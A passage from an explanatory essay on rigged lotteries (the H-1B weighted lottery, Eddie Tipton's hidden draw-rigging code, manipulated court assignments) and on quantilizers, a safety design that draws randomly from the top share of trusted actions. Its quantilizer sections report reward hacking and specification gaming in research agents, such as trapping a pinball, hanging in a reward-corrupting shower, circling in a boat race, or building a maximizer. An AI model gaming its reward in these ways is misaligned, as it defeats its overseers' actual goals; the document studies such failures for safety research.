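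If several employers register the same person, DHS uses the lowest wage level any of them gives. A friendly employer therefore cannot raise a worker's odds by adding an inflated offer. But a second, lower offer can cut the worker's entries from four to one, so a worker with one good offer now has a reason to refuse other registrations.

Some commenters wanted DHS to fill the places from wage level IV downwards, as its 2021 rule would have done, or to rank offers by salary. They cited research estimating that the weighted lottery would raise the median H-1B salary by 3%, compared with 52% under a system based on pay. DHS wanted to keep some chance for workers at every level, and thought that ranking by salary would unfairly favour certain professions and expensive cities. The weighted lottery also limits the gain from gaming the system. Moving up one wage level could raise a worker's chance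 of selection from zero to 100% under strict ranking, but by at most 19 percentage points under the weighted lottery in the example above.

The weighted system remains in use in late 2026. Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced* warned that a lawsuit might pause it, but USCIS held the first weighted selection in the spring. By July, USCIS had reached the cap and planned no second lottery, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026). The selection covers the visa year that starts in October, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B lottery changes from October 1* (2026).

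Winning has also become more expensive. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the government has extended a $100,000 entry fee through September 2027, and DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap. Employers would pay the proposed fee only after selection, when they file a petition. It would therefore make a visa less attractive without making a losing registration more expensive, and an employer that had registered six candidates for one job would pay it once.

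### The programmer who knew the numbers

Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa, wrote software that drew winning numbers. Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015) reports that 37 US states and territories used the association's random-number generators. Tipton's job barred him from playing, so friends and relatives bought or claimed tickets for him.

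The software worked normally in almost every draw. Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) describes two pieces of code hidden in one of the software's many small files. If a draw took place on one of three dates in the year, on one of two days of the week and after a certain time, the code switched to a method whose results Tipton could predict. A given date falls on one of two particular weekdays in about two years out of seven, so in a lottery with two draws a week, the code would have affected fewer than one of the roughly 104 draws a year on average.

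A security firm had inspected and approved the generator before the extra code was added, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*. The owners of most other machines Tipton had worked on had wiped or destroyed them, but investigators eventually recovered one from Wisconsin that had drawn the numbers for a $2 million jackpot. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had won that jackpot, and the prize came to $783,000, according to Courthouse News. When investigators repeated the draw on that machine, they got the same winning numbers, the ABA Journal reports.

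A jury had already convicted Tipton over a $16.5 million Iowa jackpot that the lottery never paid out. The state's supreme court overturned that conviction in June 2017 because the investigation had taken too long, but a plea deal made the ruling almost irrelevant, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. Tipton admitted tampering with the generators so that others could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas. The scheme brought in $2.2 million, The Gazette reports. *Ex-lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison* reports that he was sentenced to up to 25 years, though his lawyer expected him to serve three or four.

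The audit failed because it examined a different version of the program from the one the lotteries ran. Testing the output would hardly have helped either, because the ordinary draws were random and someone could have checked thousands of them without finding a problem.

### Choosing the judge

Many courts assign cases to judges at random so that neither the parties nor the court's president can choose who hears a case. Bulgarian law requires electronic random assignment. In late 2014, allegations arose that assignments had been manipulated at the Sofia City Court, which handles many of the country's most important cases. The European Commission, which was monitoring Bulgaria's justice system, pointed out the weakness of the country's random assignment in its January 2015 report. Bulgaria introduced a new centralised system later that year.

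A person can manipulate such a system without any secret code. Suppose a court has eight judges and a clerk wants a particular one, who has a 12.5% chance in a fair draw. If the clerk can mark six of the others as ill, on leave or overloaded, the chance rises to 50%. If the clerk can cancel a draw and run it again, five attempts give a 49% chance. The software may choose at random each time, and the final record may show only an ordinary draw.

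Court software also has to handle real absences, conflicts of interest and uneven workloads, so forbidding exclusions or repeat draws would not work. But a court can record each one, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

### Four ways a lottery fails

| Failure | What the cheat controls | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra entries | How many chances one person gets | Several employers register one H-1B worker | Count each person once and check identities |
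| A stacked pool | Who can be drawn | A clerk marks other judges as absent | Publish the pool and all exclusions before the draw |
| A controlled draw | The random event | Tipton's hidden code, or a planted boy in Venice | Use randomness that no organiser can predict or change |
| Redrawing | Which result counts | A clerk repeats a case assignment | Fix the time and number of draws in advance |

Redrawing raises the chance of winning in the same way as extra entries. If each draw succeeds a quarter of the time, someone who may reject two results and keep the third has a 58% chance of success, the same as someone with three entries. The same formula applies to repeated attempts to get a particular answer from an AI system that responds at random. Redrawing is harder to notice than extra entries because a discarded draw may leave no trace, while extra entries leave names on a list.

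Fixing one weakness in a lottery can leave others in place. The 2024 H-1B rule removed the advantage of repeat entries but would not have stopped a programmer like Tipton from rigging the draw. Similarly, the person with 83 registrations would still have had an advantage even with a perfect random-number generator.

### Why one suspicious result proves little

Suppose a politician's case goes to the one judge out of twenty who is known to be a friend. This happens by chance in 5% of fair draws. It does not follow that there is a 95% chance of cheating, because that also depends on how common cheating is. If 1% of courts rig such cases and always succeed, the probability that this court did so is

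0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%.

If the politician's next case goes to the same judge, the probability rises to 80%, and after a third such assignment it reaches 99%. This assumes that a dishonest court would rig all three cases and that nobody picked them because they looked suspicious. A journalist who searches 1,000 fairly assigned cases, each with one friendly judge in twenty, should expect about 50 to have gone to the friendly judge.

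A pattern across many draws is therefore much better evidence than one surprising result, especially if investigators decide what to look for before they see the data. In Tipton's case, six prizes linked to him over six years all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December, the ABA Journal reports. But investigators found that pattern only after they had a suspect and could trace who had claimed the prizes. The recovered machine also gave them direct evidence, which most people who lose a lottery will never have.

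### Draws that anyone can check

A better approach is to let outsiders check each draw for themselves. The organisers commit to everything they control, then use a random number that did not exist when they made the commitment. A court could do this as follows:

1. At noon it publishes the case number, a numbered list of the eight available judges and the reasons for leaving out any others.
2. It announces that it will use the random number that a named public source releases at 12:10, and the exact formula for turning that number into a choice.
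3. At 12:10 anyone can apply the formula. If it divides the number by eight and the remainder is 5, the judge numbered 5 on a list that starts at 0 gets the case.

The clerk can no longer try several draws and keep the preferred one, because only one number counts. If the court's software picks a different judge from the one that number gives, everyone can see the mismatch. A state lottery that drew its numbers this way after ticket sales closed would have exposed Tipton's code the first time it changed a result.

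If the list contains private information, the court can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short value computed from the file. In practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash, so an auditor who later receives the list can compute its hash and confirm that the court has not altered it. The list should include a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could guess likely lists and test them against the hash.

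A randomness beacon publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that releases a signed 512-bit number every minute and links each release to earlier ones, so that it cannot change past numbers without being detected. Users still have to trust the institute not to choose or learn the numbers in advance. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, reduces this problem by producing each number jointly. Nobody can predict the next number unless enough members collude.

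A few participants can also combine their own random numbers, so that a cheat would have to control every participant. Each chooses a secret number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are published, they reveal their numbers and add them up. But whoever reveals last can work out the result before anyone else and may refuse to reveal if they dislike it. If the others then start again, that person in effect gets a second draw, which raises a 25% chance of winning to 44%. The rules therefore need to include a fallback for when someone drops out, and it should not give that person another chance.

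If an agency chooses sites for surprise inspections using public randomness alone, anyone who can compute the result will know where the inspectors are going. To prevent this, the agency can commit to a secret number beforehand and combine it with the beacon's number. It reveals the secret after the inspections, and anyone can then confirm that it visited the right places. Until then, an insider who knows the secret can still warn the targets.

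None of these methods rules out a rigged pool. A beacon will choose fairly between two judges even if the other six were excluded for illnesses they didn't have, and between two passport numbers even if both belong to the same person. Someone still has to check identities and exclusions before the draw, and publishing the list in advance gives people left off it time to object.

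## The quantilizer and its guarantee

Venice's lots, Brazil's audit draws and the H-1B lottery are meant to stop people from influencing or predicting a choice. A quantilizer is an AI design that uses a random draw even when nobody is trying to cheat. It is meant for systems whose goals leave something out, so that the danger comes from the system's own search for a high score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015, and the paper appeared the following year at *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

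MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market. That goal doesn't penalize crashing the market, so a maximizer would cause a crash if that were the most profitable plan. Similarly, an AI told to reduce cancer rates might do so by making some other fatal disease more common.

Taylor's alternative needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human trader, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected profit and draws one at random from the top fraction, say the best 1%. This favours actions that are better than the trader's usual ones, but the quantilizer can only choose actions the trader might have taken, and human traders very rarely do anything that crashes the market.

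### How the draw works

Write D(a) for the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. To find Q, list the actions from the highest proxy score to the lowest and go down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. Every action above that cut-off gets

Q(a) = D(a) / q,

and every action below it gets zero. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets whatever is left. Suppose three actions have base probabilities of 5%, 20% and 75%, with the rarest scoring highest. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the first with probability 0.05 / 0.1, or 50%. The second gets the remaining 50%, and the third is never chosen.

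When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the trusted source might take.

The "top 10%" is a share of the base distribution's probability, not of the number of different actions. Extra entries like those in the H-1B lottery therefore don't improve a plan's chances. If someone writes one plan in a thousand slightly different ways, the versions split the probability that the trusted source gives to that plan. But anyone who can change the base distribution can still make a preferred plan more likely to be chosen.

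An engineer can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer without knowing the base probabilities by generating 1,000 actions from the trusted source, scoring them all and picking one of the ten best at random. Always picking the single best would be best-of-N, a common way to choose among a language model's answers. A smaller q requires the engineer to generate and score more actions for each decision, and a q of one in a million would require millions.

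### Why the hidden cost has a limit

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action *a*, meaning harm that the proxy does not count, and suppose that it is never negative. The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

1. By construction, Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The first line is the probability cap, under which no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The second line bounds the quantilizer's expected hidden harm at 1/q times that of the base distribution. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

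The proof holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful or why. The proxy doesn't have to be sensible either, since a quantilizer that ranked actions by the length of their descriptions would have the same limit. But the second line of the proof can fail if some hidden costs are negative, meaning that some actions do good that the proxy misses.

A strategy must stay within the cap to have this guarantee. If it made even one action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, all the hidden cost might lie in that action. The strategy's expected cost would then be more than 1/q times that of the base distribution.

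Taylor also proved that, for a given cap, no strategy has a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer. The cap limits the probability of each action a to D(a) / q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. A quantilizer maximizes the average score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other strategy within the cap gives a lower-scoring action some probability that could have gone to a higher-scoring one.

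Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a similar design by another route in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They study a version of best-of-N with a penalty for making answers more than a set number of times as likely as they are under the original model. The ideal policy for that version is the original model restricted to answers above a score threshold, which is the form of a quantilizer.

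### How small should q be?

A smaller q raises the average score and loosens the limit on harm. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, a quantilizer is guaranteed an average value of at least

(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

Suppose the base distribution's scores run evenly from 0 to 10 and its average hidden cost is 0.05.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
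|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | about −40 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 adds 0.45 to the score but 4.5 to the possible harm, so the guarantee is no better than that of imitation. A little optimization gets most of the benefit here because the best 10% of actions already score close to the maximum.

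The right q depends on k. In this example, if the average hidden cost were 5 or more, no quantilizer would have a better guarantee than imitation. If it were zero, no action the trusted source might take would have a hidden cost, and the system could safely choose the best of them. But k is hard to estimate because it includes harms the designers did not think of and disasters too rare to appear in the records. Without an estimate of k, the designers still know that the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's, but they can't tell whether the higher score is worth it.

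### Three possible answers

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible answers to a question.

| | Probability under the base distribution | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

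The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality, on which answer 3 gets full marks. The proxy looks trustworthy in ordinary use because it correctly ranks answer 1 above answer 2, and answer 3 is so rare that score and quality are positively correlated overall. Gans uses the example to show how training a model hard towards such a score makes its answers worse.

A maximizer always gives answer 3, with a quality of 0.40. Sampling from the base distribution gives an average of 0.74. A 0.51-quantilizer keeps answers 3 and 1, whose base probabilities add up to 0.51, and its average quality is

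(0.02 × 0.4 + 0.49 × 0.9) / 0.51 = 0.88.

The quantilizer does better than the base distribution because it never gives answer 2, and better than the maximizer because it gives answer 3 only about 4% of the time.

The value q = 0.51 is a favorable choice because it puts the cut-off exactly between answers 1 and 2. Other values give the following results.

| q | Chance of answer 3 | Average quality |
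|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 2.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.51 | 3.9% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantilizer does better than the base distribution for any q between about 0.07 and 1, so the designers have a wide margin for error. But at q = 0.02, the pool contains only the bad answer, and the quantilizer does no better than the maximizer.

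### When the limit is still too high

Suppose a trusted human trader would crash the market in one decision out of a million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on that trader would crash it in at most one decision out of ten thousand. The rate reaches that limit if the crash is among the most profitable 1% of plans, which is quite possible, since a crash can be very profitable to whoever causes it.

A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a crash may still be too high. If a crash would cost $10 billion, the human's expected hidden cost is $10,000 per decision, and the quantilizer's could be $1 million. To be sure of making up for the added risk, the quantilizer would have to earn at least $990,000 more than the human on every decision. Few people would accept those odds even once if money could not repair the harm, and a system that makes many decisions takes the risk each time.

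The base probability is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in a million decisions, an observer would need to see about three million decisions without a disaster. No such record exists for most human activities, so the designers would have to rely on their judgement of the person or model they are copying.

The cap also applies to building another AI to do the job, an action that particularly worries AI researchers. An agent that only has to reach a good enough score might do so by creating a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this problem because people would hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximizer, so the action has a very low base probability. *soft optimizer*, a wiki page on designs that limit how hard an AI optimizes, treats this as the key idea in Taylor's proposal.

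According to the same wiki page, a quantilizer will probably not achieve good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely as things stand, because the cap limits the chance of success as well as disaster. If a scientist has a one in a billion chance of finding a cure on a given attempt, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that scientist has at most a one in ten million chance. The design suits tasks that people can already do fairly well and that need doing somewhat better.

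### Why the system has to draw

A system that always took the action at the 95th percentile of the ranking would not get the same protection as one that chooses at random. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and the base distribution's average hidden cost is 1. All of that cost could lie in a single action, which would then have a hidden cost of 1,000. A system that always takes the same action might always take that one, so its worst-case cost is 1,000. A system that draws at random from the top 100 takes the costly action at most one time in a hundred, so its worst-case expected cost is 10.

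Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a fixed choice is even worse when the actions form a continuum, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel. Each exact angle then has a base probability of zero, so an enormous loss at one angle adds nothing to the base distribution's average, and a system that always picks that angle has no limit on its losses. Methods that add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy score and then take the single best action have the same problem, because they still take one action for certain.

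Always choosing the same action is much less risky when that action is already common. Taking an action for certain makes it 1/D(a) times as likely as before, so always giving answer 1 in Gans's example only about doubles its probability. But when the options are long plans or pages of text, almost every one has a tiny base probability.

This argument has the same structure as matching pennies, with the hidden cost in Ben's place, but it doesn't require an actual opponent. The designers don't know where the cost lies, and they want a rule that does tolerably well wherever it is. By the averaging argument, some fixed action does at least as well as the draw for any particular pattern of costs. But the best action depends on the pattern, and every fixed action does terribly under some pattern.

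Zollman's objection to the traveller's weighted coin applies here too. Once a quantilizer has drawn one of the 1,000 actions, the worst-case cost of that action is again 1,000. The guarantee covers only the average over possible draws, so a supervisor can't use it to conclude that the chosen action is safe. Rejecting actions that look dangerous may well help. But if someone can keep redrawing until an action looks profitable enough, the original cap no longer holds.

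### What a Bayesian would do instead

A Bayesian would subtract each action's expected hidden cost from its score and choose the action with the highest adjusted score, without a random draw. In Gans's example, suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that answer 3 has a hidden flaw with a cost of 0.5. She lowers its score by 0.15, from 0.64 to 0.49, and chooses answer 1, which scores 0.62. The quality is 0.90, slightly better than the 0.51-quantilizer's 0.88. But if she puts the chance of a flaw below 4%, she chooses answer 3 every time, and the quality drops to 0.40. The quantilizer's 0.88 does not depend on her estimate.

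Designers can also improve a quantilizer if they know where in the ranking the harmful actions are. If they knew that the top 2% was full of answers that exploit the proxy, they could leave it out and draw from the next 49%. In Gans's example, that would always give answer 1. Without such knowledge, skipping the top lowers the average score and does not strengthen the guarantee, since the hidden harm might just as well be in the actions that remain.

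Taylor's guarantee is more useful when people don't understand how the proxy goes wrong, because it requires only that the trusted source rarely does serious harm. A designer may know that an experienced trader is safe without being able to list the ways a trading program could be dangerous.

Some methods assume more than Taylor does but less than a full set of probabilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, which serves as the base distribution. It seeks the policy with the best worst-case true reward, which means maximizing the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A known correlation fixes the average squared error, given the spread of the two rewards, so it leaves less room for one enormous error on a rare action than a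 limit on average cost does. However, designers can only measure the correlation on behaviour they have already seen, so a disaster that has never happened would not affect their estimate.

### What the hidden effects must be like

The proof of Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out only harm. In Carey's version, the proxy may also leave out benefits, so an action's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden effect that can be positive or negative. The only assumption about the trusted source is that its hidden effects average at least −k, so they do at most k net harm on average.

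| Limits on the hidden effect of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most B, harm unlimited | Quantilizer with a suitable q | Average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q, minus B(1 − q)/q |
| Harm at most L, benefit unlimited | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score minus L, or base average score minus k |
| Neither limited | Imitation | Base average score minus k |

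**Limited benefits.** If B is zero, this is Taylor's original guarantee. A positive B weakens the guarantee because hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the base distribution's average. The last term grows quickly as q falls, from B at q = 0.5 to 99B at q = 0.01.

In Gans's example, the proxy undervalues answer 1 by 0.28 and answer 2 by 0.12. Adding 0.28 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the errors into hidden costs of 0, 0.16 and 0.52, which average 0.089 under the base distribution. The 0.51-quantilizer has an average raised score of 0.90, so its guaranteed quality is 0.90 − 0.089/0.51, or about 0.73. Its actual quality is 0.88, but the guarantee is slightly below the 0.74 that imitation achieves. The guarantee is lower than the actual quality because someone who knew only the average cost would have to allow for the chance that all of it fell on answer 1. A quantilizer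 can therefore do much better than its guarantee, and the guarantee does not ensure that it will beat the people it copies.

If the scores run evenly from 0 to 10, and no action does more than 1 unit of hidden harm but some may do any amount of hidden good, a maximizer is guaranteed 10 − 1 = 9 and a 0.1-quantilizer only 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Every action in the quantilizer's pool could do the full unit of harm, while actions outside the pool do enough good to keep the base distribution's average harm low. The quantilizer therefore risks the same harm as the maximizer and has a lower score. Imitation would be better than maximizing if the largest possible harm were 8 instead of 1, because it would guarantee 4.95 (with k at 0.05) and maximizing only 2.

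If the hidden harm an action can do is limited, the maximizer can have the better guarantee even when there are no hidden benefits. In the same example, the best quantilizer had a guarantee of 9.0, but the maximizer would be guaranteed 9.5 if no action could do more than 0.5 of hidden harm. A quantilizer's lower score is worth accepting only when a single bad action could do a great deal of damage.

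Suppose neither hidden harm nor hidden good has a limit, and a trusted source takes actions X and Y half the time each. X does a million units of hidden harm and Y a million units of hidden good, so the average is zero and the source looks harmless. A strategy that takes X 60% of the time and Y 40% has an expected hidden effect of −200,000. The million could be any number, so the expected loss has no limit. Carey proves that the same thing can happen to every strategy other than exact imitation of the source, because any other strategy must take some action more often than the source does and another less often.

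Many ordinary jobs include valuable work that nobody measures. Suppose a maintenance engineer spends one day in ten on safety checks, and each of those days prevents accidents that would do 100 units of harm. The checks then have an average benefit of 10 units a day, but the proxy counts only completed repairs. A quantilizer that ranks the engineer's days by repairs and draws from the top half would do only things the engineer already does, but it would never choose a day of safety checks, so their benefit would be lost.

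MIRI reports that Taylor identified a related weakness. Quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. Small everyday choices can have large consequences much later, some good and some bad. These may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could exclude the actions with good consequences and make the harmful ones up to 1/q times as likely.

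Whether benefits are limited depends on the task. For an AI that runs a company or does research on its own, almost any action might have large effects in either direction, and imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee. Limited benefits are more plausible for a narrow task where the person being copied does little unmeasured good, such as choosing a delivery route. Taylor also described a "targeted-impact" version, which has to keep its impact low only within a specified domain. Carey expects quantilizers to be useful in some cases where they have no guarantee. In tests on three simulated tasks, they did not do best on the one where the guarantee applied.

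## Quantilizers in experiments and over many decisions

Taylor's proof covers a single decision by an agent that can sample exactly from the base distribution. In practice, a system has to learn that distribution from examples, and most useful tasks take many decisions. A few small experiments show how well the learning works. Repeated decisions raise a separate problem because the probability cap can grow with every step.

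### Three games with the wrong reward

In 2019 Carey changed three standard reinforcement learning tasks so that the agent's reward was only a proxy for good performance. The tasks were Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a simulated one-legged robot; and Video Pinball, an Atari game.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True performance | What the maximizer did |
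|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Each demonstration was a complete game. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the games and with a maximizer trained on the proxy.

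On all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but performed badly, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also much better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore true of the maximizers but not of imitation. The paper also reports q inconsistently, with a range from 0.125 to 0.5 in the description of the methods but values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 in a figure caption. The one clear improvement over imitation used q = 0.01, which is outside the range in the methods.

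With q = 0.01, a quantilizer learns from about 38 games of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and only four of pinball. In pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. Imitating higher-scoring games should have raised it, so the networks apparently failed to copy those games. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, so the experiment hardly tested the guarantee.

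The Hopper result does not test the random draw either. The network estimated how likely a good player was to move each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, and the robot then made the average of these movements. It would make the same movement whenever it was in the same position, so the probability cap did not apply. Carey expected the success because the games with the most forward lean were also better games. The result is evidence for copying the highest-scoring demonstrations when the proxy works well across ordinary human play.

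### When the reward sensor is faulty

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested an actual random draw. They study agents that see a false reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that taking a shower makes its reward sensor malfunction and give the highest possible reading, so a maximizer would stay in the shower.

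Their quantilizer first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The pool therefore depends on a fixed threshold instead of a top fraction. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and at most m of the N states are corrupt. Suppose also that good states are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all states qualify for the pool. The pool then contains at least (1 − δ)N states, and the agent's average true reward is at least

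δ · [1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)].

The best threshold is 1 − √(m/N). If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and at least 32 states qualify. The agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its average true reward is at least 0.94.

Under the same conditions, a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for false rewards can get almost no true reward. It settles on the state whose observed reward it considers most promising, and in the worst case that state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues accept that randomness would not help if corrupt states were scattered by chance. But in their examples, the errors occur in exactly the states the agent prefers.

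They also ran agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Its last column gives the result of picking evenly at random among the corrupt tile and the good ones.

| Good tiles | Maximizer | Maximizer with random noise (softmax) | Quantilizer, three thresholds | Even draw |
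|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four good tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as the theory predicts. With one good tile, its result fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.8. All these thresholds leave the same two tiles to choose from, so the random choice between them cannot by itself explain the fall. These figures are averages over runs that differed widely, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

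Random noise helped the maximizer very little. To see why, suppose one door leads to a good room and 99 doors lead to a single room with a faulty sensor. An agent that picks a door at random ends up in the bad room 99% of the time, while one that picks a room at random has an even chance of either. The extra doors raise the bad room's odds just as multiple registrations raised a worker's odds in the old H-1B lottery.

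The same thing can happen when an agent draws among whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in every situation. If many high-scoring policies get their reward from the same corrupt state, the draw only affects how the agent reaches that state. Everitt and colleagues propose choosing policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states and giving each policy a chance proportional to the size of its set. They call this version impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy.

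They are more optimistic about using a quantilizer in a boat-racing game where an AI kept circling to hit the same targets and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantilizer that gave up about 20% of the score could choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

### How the cap grows with each step

A quantilizer that makes a new draw at every step can produce sequences of actions that the trusted source would almost never produce. Suppose a human trader has a one in ten chance of doubling the size of a bet each day, independently of other days. The trader would double it ten days in a row only once in ten billion ten-day periods. But if doubling has the highest expected profit every day, a 0.1-quantilizer is certain to double the bet every day. This makes each day's action ten times more likely than it was for the trader, which the cap allows,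 but it makes the ten-day sequence ten billion times more likely.

In general, over T steps the cap on a whole plan is

(1/q)^T.

If the system instead draws once from the trader's complete ten-day plans, the cap stays at 1/q. Ten doublings in a row then happen at most once in a billion periods.

This growth matters only when the harm depends on how the actions combine. If each decision has its own hidden harm and these harms add up, the expected total is still at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. A system could therefore plan a hundred unrelated deliveries with a separate draw for each. The trader's bets are related, because ten doublings in a row raise the stake to 1,024 times the original.

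Designers could keep the overall cap at 10 by optimizing less at each step.

| Steps | Cap on a whole plan with q = 0.1 at each step | q at each step for an overall cap of 10 | Share of the base distribution ruled out at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.79 | 21% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

A coding agent that takes a thousand steps could then avoid only the worst 0.2% of its usual actions at each step, which is hardly different from imitation.

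A single draw over whole plans makes better use of the same cap, but it also gives up a lot of performance. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the trusted source's scores on each step are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Method | Average total score | Cap on a whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50 | 1 |
| New draw at each step, q = 0.79 | 60 | 10 |
| One draw from the top 10% of whole plans | 66 | 10 |
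| New draw at each step, q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 billion |

No system, however well engineered, could regularly score 95 and stay within the cap of 10. Fewer than one in three billion of the trusted source's plans score 95 or more, so a system that regularly reaches 95 must make some very rare plans common.

### Quantilal control

Many long tasks fall between these cases, since their steps affect one another but much of the possible harm comes from particular situations. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy studies quantilal control, a version of quantilization for such tasks. It limits how much time an agent spends in each state, relative to the trusted source.

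The model consists of a set of states, and each action changes the probabilities of what state comes next. Every state has a visible reward and a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The designers know only that the trusted source's average penalty is at most η. The agent then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − η · R.

R is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the agent spends in a state to the share the trusted source spends there. The formula gives the policy's guaranteed value, because in the worst case the whole hidden penalty comes from the state with the largest ratio.

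Suppose a human operator drives a delivery robot on back streets 60% of the time, on main roads 38% and across private land 2%. The rewards for these routes are 2, 5 and 10 a minute, respectively, and η is 0.5.

| R | Back streets | Main roads | Private land | Average reward | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 60% | 38% | 2% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 76% | 4% | 4.6 | 3.6 |
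| 2.5 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 5.25 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 (maximizer) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 | −15.0 |

The best choice is R = 2.5, which more than doubles the time on private land but keeps it to 5%. If the robot can divide its time as it likes, this is the same as an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.4 that draws among places. On a real map, it might have to cross back streets to reach a main road, so ranking the places would not be enough. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the exact best policy in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of states. In general the policy has to include random choices, but it can base them on the current state alone.

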